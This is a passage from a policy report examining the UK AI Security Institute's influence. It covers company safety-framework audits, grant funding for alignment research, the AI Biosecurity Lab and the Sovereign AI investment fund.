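The most detailed audit is by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0%, for a topic the company does not mention, to 100%. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

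The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would score 54%, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores. Still, no AI company has tried to reach the ideal that 100% represents, and the ranking matters more than the absolute scores.

One criterion covers what a company commits to share with governments and other companies, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored 25% or less on it. The table shows the companies whose scores Stelling and colleagues discuss individually.

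| Company | Overall score | Sharing score | What the company commits to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | Notice to a US government entity when a model needs more than a set level of protection; dangerous weapons-related capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | Threat intelligence with industry; more detailed information with the UAE government |
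| Amazon | 18% | 75% | Threat patterns with other developers and government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | Listed types of information, which it "aims" to share with unnamed authorities |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | Nothing specific, though it mentions working with government |

G42's score needs a caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the audit discloses.

OpenAI scored 10%, but in 2025 it gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and an internal policy, far more than its framework commits it to. Anthropic scored 90%, yet AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, by which time Anthropic had replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored. On this evidence, a framework is a poor guide to how much a company shares with a government tester. Sharing seems to depend more on working relationships and on what the White House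 wants.

The frameworks also give testers little protection. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. If AISI wants to publish something a developer dislikes, it must rely on its own agreement with that developer.

### A broader index of company safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from safety tests to whistleblowing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

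| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No | No |
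| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No | No |

Of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, four got lower grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. The two editions are not quite comparable, because the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents. The grades also partly reflect how companies deal with the institute, because answering its survey is one of the 37 indicators.

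The index and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as the best, but the two results are not fully independent. The institute took its framework indicators and evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. Rankings can differ widely when auditors work separately. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard that counts research and other conduct as well as documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

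### The pledge that companies weakened

Companies' hardest promise in the Seoul text was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the panel's view that these changes had undermined frameworks across the industry.

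The companies had promised to explain changes to their safety commitments. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 and explained why at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and weakened its promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, saying only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced some specific thresholds with vaguer ones and allowed itself to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released.

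That last change is easy to defend for a single company, since holding back a model does little good if a rival sells an equally dangerous one. But if every company does it, risk can keep rising. As an invented example, suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 5% more risk than the other's latest. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start, though no single release raised it by more than 5%. A fixed threshold would have stopped this, and under the Seoul text, companies were to set their thresholds in advance.

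The commitments may have kept the companies from dropping their pledges sooner, but neither the British nor the South Korean government could hold the companies to the promise once it became expensive.

### Whose influence the documents show

Companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit may have done so on their own initiative, because researchers persuaded them, or to prepare for binding laws, rather than because of the summit.

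Companies wrote the earliest documents on their own initiative. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by these three. Wording that a company framework shares with the Seoul text, such as references to thresholds, is therefore weak evidence of government influence, because the governments may have got the idea from the companies.

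The companies, in turn, seem to have got the idea of a frontier safety policy partly from researchers. METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023, and it still offers template drafts to developers. SaferAI also helped G42 with its policy.

The timing of the frameworks is better evidence of government influence. When the commitments were announced, 17 of the eventual 20 signatories had no framework. By March 2025, according to a copy of the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only nine still lacked one, counting IBM and Samsung. Eight companies had published frameworks in those ten months, which included the Paris deadline. NVIDIA published one later in 2025, but none of the remaining signatories had done so by December.

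Law can't fully explain this cluster. The EU's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and California did not pass Senate Bill 53 until that September. The EU had already passed its AI Act, so a company with European customers could anticipate the rules, but Naver and G42 probably had less reason to worry about either law and published anyway. For most of the eight, the most likely reason seems to be a government deadline with a public list of who had signed.

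Law better explains the later revisions. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires a framework. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines for these rules approached. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, whose rules on reporting incidents refer to the California and EU laws.

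OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, though California law still requires it to report critical incidents within 15 days. The voluntary text from most companies offered governments very little, even though the signatories had promised to share information with them.

Fines may also encourage companies to write vaguer rules, since they can be punished for breaking the rules they set for themselves. The auditors can't tell whether this has happened, because there are several possible reasons why xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their rules.

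It is reasonable to credit researchers and the leading companies with the idea, the Seoul process with spreading it to perhaps eight or nine more companies, and legislation with now making it compulsory. The summit probably influenced the three strongest developers least.

### What the US institute added to a company's score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audits an earlier set of commitments, collected by the White House in 2023, and gives a rare measurement of what a safety body contributed. It breaks eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them before discussing the rest. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest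 at 13%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of their August 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Without its agreement, OpenAI would have scored 24 out of 30 instead of 25 and still come at least joint first. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the institute's consortium. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for membership, since they found no evidence that companies passed confidential information to the government through the consortium.

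So the institute accounts for one or two points in 30. This shows that the tests were a small part of what companies had promised, not how useful they were. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a common selection problem. They recommend requiring companies to say what they changed because of a commitment. Such statements would be self-serving, but specific enough for others to challenge.

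### Guidance for ordinary firms

Most firms that use AI will never train a frontier model or deal with an AISI tester, so governments reach them through guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published that December, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with free software that firms can use to check their own systems against a list of principles.

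Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI and that government-backed institutes have spread to more countries. It describes progress as uneven and slower than the spread of AI. These trends don't show that the institutes influenced organisations' policies. A bank, for example, may write an AI policy because its privacy lawyers, its insurer or a large customer asked for one.

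How much to trust a firm's claim to follow guidance depends on the guidance. A firm can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 from an outside auditor, so a buyer can ask to see it. NIST issues no certificate for its framework, and a firm that says it "uses" the framework may have reorganised its approval process or may only have circulated the document. A survey that asks only whether firms use the framework will count both. Claims to use AI Verify are just as hard to interpret unless the firm shows its test report. A better survey question would ask for one decision that the firm made differently because of the guidance.

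Some American states give companies a legal advantage for following this voluntary text. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence to businesses that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect. California's law for frontier developers requires them to describe how they build national and international standards into their own frameworks.

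Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm faces a 2% chance each year of a $1 million penalty, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If the defence it gets from following NIST's guidance would defeat half of such claims, the guidance is worth $10,000 a year to the firm, which will adopt it if the paperwork costs less than that. The guidance therefore creates a real incentive even though it is voluntary. But the firm is paying for evidence that will satisfy a court, and it may do no more than that, whether or not its systems are any safer.

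### Who uses Inspect

Adoption of software is easier to trace than adoption of guidance. Organizations outside the British government report in their own technical documentation that they use AISI's Inspect toolkit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs benchmarks with it. METR switched to it from a platform METR had built itself, which is stronger evidence of AISI's influence because METR already had a working alternative.

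Inspect's use inside frontier developers is harder to establish because a company can run it on its own computers without telling anyone. Download counts don't help much, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Public code that depends on Inspect is better evidence, but it mostly shows how researchers use it rather than what a company does in the weeks before a launch.

Even widespread use of a shared toolkit would be a modest influence. It makes one group's tests easier for another to repeat, but it does not determine which dangers a company tests for or how the company responds to a bad score.

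### Policies on paper and in practice

None of these audits can show whether a company follows its own policy. The Future of Life Institute concedes it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Anthropic's and Meta's entries in the index describe their frameworks as substantially implemented, but no outsider has confirmed either. Auditors in the SaferAI study looked only at the frameworks, so scores depend on how thorough and well written the document is, regardless of how careful the company is in practice.

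Companies sometimes depart from their stated policies. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual published summary of its tests. xAI's draft framework had included numerical limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

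Another weakness of surveys is that the firms with the most to hide are the least likely to reply. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's own survey, and they averaged 1.83 on its index, while the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. Part of that gap exists because replying earns credit and gives the graders more to go on, but anyone who judged the industry from the replies alone would think it much safer than the full index suggests.

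Companies may also be getting tired of requests for information. Stanford CRFM asks developers for reports for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores them on what they disclose. Developers engaged less with the latest edition than before, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

Company policies also change faster than auditors can score them. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic was on version 3.4 of its policy in 2026, while SaferAI's published score is for version 2.2. California's law may produce better evidence than any of these scorecards, because a prosecutor who thinks a company has broken its own framework can demand internal records. The first such case would show whether anyone at the company had used the framework to make decisions.

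## Grant records: who pays for safety research

Grants are firmer evidence of priorities than company safety frameworks, which cost almost nothing to rewrite. A funder has to commit a sum and usually names who gets it. AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, combines public money with money from several of the companies whose models AISI tests.

The project pays for research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and on control, which tries to prevent harm from a system that isn't aligned. Applicants have to address one of the two, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*.

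### How the Alignment Project grew to £27 million

AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and the British public funders UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk science. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also took part, along with two smaller private funders.

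In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three more private funders joined the UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development. They added £12 million, raising the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The awards went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

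That makes the average grant about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about 21% of the total and nearly half of the February increase. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects.

Grants varied widely around the average, from £50,000 to £1 million. Neither announcement separates cash from computing credits, and they state the value of only one partner's contribution, OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the £27 million came from British taxpayers, or how much private money each pound of public funding attracted.

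### How AISI chose the projects

In the first form, applicants had to write only 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would produce and 200 on its budget. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply, though companies faced extra conditions.

AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results, so the first reading must have been quick if AISI kept to it. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight.

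Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final version, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, so sponsors did not vote on proposals they had helped to write. Sixty of the 101 shortlisted applicants received funding.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so other governments could use the competition to choose and fund researchers at home. Canada seems to have done this. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that CIFAR's Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program was paying for the work of two Amii fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who were among four Canadians chosen.

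As well as cash, winners could get cloud computing and free use of commercial models, which matter to academics who can't afford large experiments. Projects with commercial prospects could also get private investment. AISI's alignment team offered to advise winners throughout. AISI paid the cash monthly in arrears, and only after recipients had reported on agreed milestones, so a small organisation needed savings to start.

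The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, compared with 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A university can easily take four months just to hire a researcher. Such short grants suit people who already have a team, but they do little to train new researchers.

### What won

The winning projects came from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI described three of them in detail.

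LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible to reduce the risk of deception.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember or forget, a choice that designers of human institutions don't have.

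Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein's method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to predict and steer the result. The grant pays for tests at a larger scale.

None of this work would fix a jailbreak in time for a launch next month, so it is less likely to crowd out developers' own spending. It will take years to find out whether the ideas are any good.

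### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said that a second round of *The Alignment Project*, run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), would open that summer. According to a later notice on the project, AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant schemes.

AISI gave no reason in the notice. One likely cause is that much of the alignment team that had run the project left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. Its main office will be in Berkeley, California. Resolution soon received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs, according to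 its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

At the October 2026 exchange rate, the grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project shared among 60 teams. The unconditional $108 million alone is three times the project's total. Several of the people who ran this public scheme left for a single organisation with far more money.

That is bad for AISI's grant-making, but it is also a form of influence. Irving's team worked with Timaeus while at AISI, and Resolution describes that experience as one of the main reasons for joining forces. AISI may have shaped where private money goes more by bringing these researchers together than by any grant it made. However, Irving had already worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he could probably have raised money without AISI.

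### Other public schemes

AISI ran two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. Its Systemic Safety Grants, for research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets depend on AI, opened in October 2024 and went to 20 projects in April 2025. *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants* (Cummings, 2026) puts the total at about £4 million. Each grant was capped at £200,000, so nearly every project would have had to get the maximum to reach that total. The £4 million may therefore be the budget rather than what AISI paid.

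The £5 million Challenge Fund capped grants at £200,000, so it could support at least 25 projects if the AI Security Institute spent it all. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund was for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024, put £59 million into a single idea, far more than the Alignment Project's opening budget, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government also announced in 2024, started with £8 million of public money, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*. It works on the security of Britain and its NATO allies, so probably only part of its research will make AI systems themselves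 safer.

Grants are a small part of AISI's work. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put government funding for the institute at £360 million. The Alignment Project's total funding, not all of which came from AISI, is less than 8% of that amount.

### Public grants beside private money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million.

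Transformer gives a much lower figure for 2024, about $12 million, but it counted only technical alignment and oversight projects. On that count, the Alignment Project's opening £15 million (about $20 million) was more than the biggest philanthropic funder had spent in a year. On Coefficient Giving's broader count it was about an eighth. Both comparisons are fair if the reader knows which kind of research they cover. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy was its own main funder.)

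Other private money is spread more widely. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. That is nearly as much as the Alignment Project gave to 60 teams in total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, runs an AI Safety Fund that gave just over $5 million to 11 recipients in one round, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

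| Scheme or funder | Date | Amount | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Announced 2024 | £59 million | Public |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Announced 2024 | £8 million to start | Public |
| AISI, Systemic Safety Grants | Awarded April 2025 | About £4 million | Public |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Launched March 2025 | £5 million | Public |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 to February 2026 | Over £27 million | Public, company and philanthropic |
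| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | One round, undated | Over $5 million | Industry and philanthropic |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Philanthropic |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Philanthropic |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Philanthropic |

The five British schemes total £103 million (about $138 million), including the private money in the Alignment Project. That is well under half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, even though the British sums cover more than one year.

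Companies' spending on their own safety research is probably larger still, but it is hard to estimate. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment but gives no figure. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, most of which presumably had nothing to do with safety. If it spent 1% of that on safety research (an invented share), the total would be $120 million, over three times the size of the Alignment Project. Any estimate would also depend on what counts as safety, because a filter that blocks abuse protects both the public and the company's business.

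The public schemes are therefore too small to change how much safety research gets done overall, but they can still affect who does it. The Alignment Project's open call reached 466 institutions, some of which a private funder would never have spoken to. Coefficient Giving moves faster. It confirmed Resolution's grant within six weeks of the first conversation and approved another, of $10 million, in 12 days, while the Alignment Project took more than five months from its deadline to its announcement.

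### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a much larger mix of public and company resources. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million of government money, and it will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, plus technical support, according to the launch text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research, but no sum is stated.

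*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, wrongly gives all these amounts in euros instead of pounds. It equates the lab's 100 million with $134 million, the same dollar figure that Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* gives for £100 million. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 0.7472 pounds to the dollar, £100 million comes to $133.8 million.

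CNA's headline figure, "around £600 million", covers the whole package that the government announced that day. The items it prices add up to £621 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity: the lab, and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens
- £130 million for cyber defence
- £120 million more for AISI
- £120 million for British AI companies, half for investment and half for research and procurement contracts
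- £86 million for smaller items, including research on AI's economic effects and a chip design academy.

The £200 million in credits is not part of this total. Reports that put the lab's backing at £300 million add cash to credits, although £1 of credits is not worth the same as £1 of cash. The lab can hire a virologist with cash but can spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's products. Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. If serving £1 of model use costs a developer 40p (an invented figure), £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £80 million. Anthropic committed only "up to" its sum, so the actual figure could be lower if the lab uses less.

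The lab belongs in the record of safety funding because one of its aims is to protect people from biological threats that AI makes easier to create, though it will not test models or pay for alignment research. Public money also matters more in biosecurity than in alignment. Coefficient Giving had committed just over $150 million to biosecurity in 2026 when it published its figures, not much more than the government's $134 million for one lab. The government has not said how many years its money must last.

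### Would the partners have spent the money anyway?

If OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the other funders would have spent the same sums on similar research anyway, the Alignment Project changed where the money went but did not add any. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* offers some evidence that the project did add something. OpenAI gave its money after AISI had reviewed the proposals, and said the grant would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could be funded in that round. Without AISI, OpenAI would have had to find and assess those projects itself or leave that to another funder. Its £5.6 million was enough for about 12 projects at the average grant size.

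The philanthropic partners are weaker evidence that AISI's competition brought new money into safety research. Schmidt Sciences also backed FAR.AI in 2025, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to pay for AI safety work, so both would probably have spent the money on other safety work. Canada's share was not new money either, because it had already budgeted for its own institute, though joining AISI's competition saved it from running a separate competition.

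In the extreme case where the philanthropies and governments would have spent their money anyway but OpenAI and Microsoft would not have, the February increase contained at least £5.6 million of new money plus whatever Microsoft gave. If OpenAI would also have funded outside research anyway, the new money might be close to nothing. It can't have been more than £12 million unless AISI also attracted some of the original £15 million.

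OpenAI's credits for the Biosecurity Lab come with access through the company's own programme, Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI evidently wanted to give its models to people who defend against biological threats, so at least part of its contribution would probably have gone to that work without the lab.

AISI could narrow the range by tracking the 41 shortlisted projects that it didn't fund. They had passed the same first review as the winners and received the same four weeks of help. The grants added more if fewer of these projects have since gone ahead with other money. Economists have used near-misses to study research grants in other fields. The 800 applications are poor evidence of unmet need, because the form was so short that a well-funded laboratory could have applied without needing the money.

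More money may not lead to much more research. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution also names a shortage of experienced researchers as one obstacle and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. The best counterargument is that grants can bring new people into alignment research. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT and a physicist at Stanford, and a public competition across 42 countries is well suited to finding such people.

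### Companies that fund their own tester

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all support a fund that AISI runs, and AISI tests models from at least OpenAI and Anthropic. One worry is that AISI's staff will be reluctant to upset a donor. Another is that donors will steer research towards questions they find convenient. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle favour projects that help its products and ignore any that might embarrass it.

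People from the companies also advise the project. The board meant to guide its direction includes Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals.

The conflict of interest extends beyond companies. Bengio advises the project, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. He may have had no part in the decision, and LawZero's proposal may well have deserved the money, but the application guidance has no rule for this situation. A published list of who stepped back from which decision would easily settle whether he was involved.

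Several arrangements limit the companies' influence. OpenAI says its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the grant. The money pays outside researchers, not AISI's testers. Even if it went straight into AISI's budget, £5.6 million would be less than a tenth of one year's funding, so AISI could carry on without it. A body that depended on fees from the companies it tests would be much more vulnerable to their influence.

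AISI's conduct since then is mildly reassuring, because it published its unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI's grant.

Resolution's founders also gave independence as their reason for not joining an AI company. They wrote that "we might need to yell", since some of their research could show that alignment is too hard. But they expect much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Researchers who avoid company grants may therefore still depend on the companies' success.

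The Biosecurity Lab presents the more serious conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic supply two-thirds of its resources, measured at face value, and biological misuse is one of the main dangers AISI tests their models for. A minister who relies on those companies to help detect the next outbreak has a reason not to quarrel with them over a failed safety test. Matt Clifford, the Anthropic executive who welcomed the lab, was previously the prime minister's adviser on AI, which adds to the impression of closeness between the government and the companies.

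The lab will be separate from AISI and will have support from a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government had not named at launch. Making the credits irrevocable for a fixed number of years would also help, because the companies could not then use the threat of withdrawing them as leverage. Neither the lab nor the government has published such terms.

### Should AISI fund research at all?

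In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should not become a research funder because of the staff time it would take. They wrote that AISI's technical experts are its most valuable asset and that it should use them where nobody else could do the job. AISI had already run three grant schemes by then, so in practice they were asking it to stop funding research.

A good grant scheme, such as the Alignment Project, takes a lot of expert time. If each of the 101 research sponsors' assignments took one day a week for four weeks (the one day a week is a guess), the total would be 404 working days, nearly two years of one expert's time, before the final review or any mentoring of the winners. Those experts could otherwise be looking for jailbreaks. The cancelled second round also shows how fragile such a scheme is when it depends on one small team.

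OpenAI made the opposite case when it chose AISI to distribute its grant. AISI had a pool of reviewed proposals, experience running grant schemes, and a mandate to deal with serious AI risks. Its testers also know which safeguards fail and which questions the companies can't answer, knowledge that a general research council would have to get from AISI. The mentoring is probably the hardest part of the package for recipients to get elsewhere.

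Another reason to have a public funder, whether or not it is AISI, is that researchers need somewhere else to apply for funding if Coefficient Giving overlooks their area. Coefficient Giving is so large that its judgement shapes the field, and it is currently Resolution's only funder.

The two sides partly agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop research agendas with ARIA, help set priorities and lend its technical teams. ARIA and UKRI are funding agencies and already partners in the Alignment Project. One of them could run the next competition and hold the companies' contributions, while AISI writes the research questions and mentors a smaller number of winners. AISI would keep the work that needs its expertise, and OpenAI's money would go to a body that doesn't test OpenAI's models.

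## Investment and market data: startups, investors and auditors

The UK government also invests in AI companies. Its Sovereign AI fund opened in April 2026 with £500 million, more than 18 times what the Alignment Project gave out in grants. A company that sells shares must agree terms with the buyer, so ministers could use the fund to make British AI companies safer as well as help them grow.

### What Sovereign AI offers

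The fund works like a venture capital firm, buying small stakes in young companies and hoping that a few will grow. A typical stake costs £1 million to £10 million, but the fund does not comment on individual amounts, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. It promises to match private investors' terms and adds things that only a government can offer. These include up to 1 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time on national supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help selling to public bodies.

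The fund's first stake was in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips and AI models work together. Six other startups got supercomputer time instead: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. According to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the fund also has a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them, which lets it take up a share offer before an outside investor does.

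This right gives the government a cheap option to invest. In a hypothetical example, a startup uses £2 million of free computing and then agrees to sell an outside investor a £5 million stake. The fund can take the stake itself if the startup has done well and pass if it hasn't. This can hurt the startup, because an outside investor may not want to spend weeks checking a company if the government can take the stake at the end. The right could therefore drive away some of the private money that the free computing was meant to attract.

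According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government planned to split October's extra £120 million equally between the fund, which will expand into robotics and manufacturing, and its procurement scheme, through which public bodies buy new AI products from small British firms. The final sum was probably £140 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, puts the procurement share at £80 million rather than £60 million. The higher figure fits later ones better, since the scheme began with up to £100 million and ministers were calling it a £180 million programme by December.

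### Is safety a condition of support?

Sovereign AI's published terms include no safety condition. Applicants for supercomputer time had to meet four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a plan for growth, technical quality and a real need for the computing. Companies that receive equity investment or computing also undergo due diligence and have to obey the law, including copyright law, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The legal requirement adds little on safety, because Britain has no law that sets safety rules for frontier developers. Due diligence may include questions about safety, but the fund's website does not list the questions.

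Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* treats safety as something to invest in, naming "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of five priority sectors. One of the procurement scheme's first four challenges also concerns the safe use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Bidders must give an organisation's security chief a way to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting, or to reduce that risk through better design, monitoring and controls. The other three challenges are about health service productivity, military AI and cheaper computing.

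The awards announced so far have mostly gone to the other sectors.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it makes | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Callosum | Software that combines different chips | Shares |
| May | Ineffable Intelligence | New learning algorithms | Shares |
| May | Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Shares |
| 11 November | Fractile | Chips for running AI | Shares |
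| 23 November | Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | Shares |
| 2 December | Arondite | Software for running AI across defence systems | Contract |
| 2 December | Doubleword | Cheaper computing for government AI | Contract |

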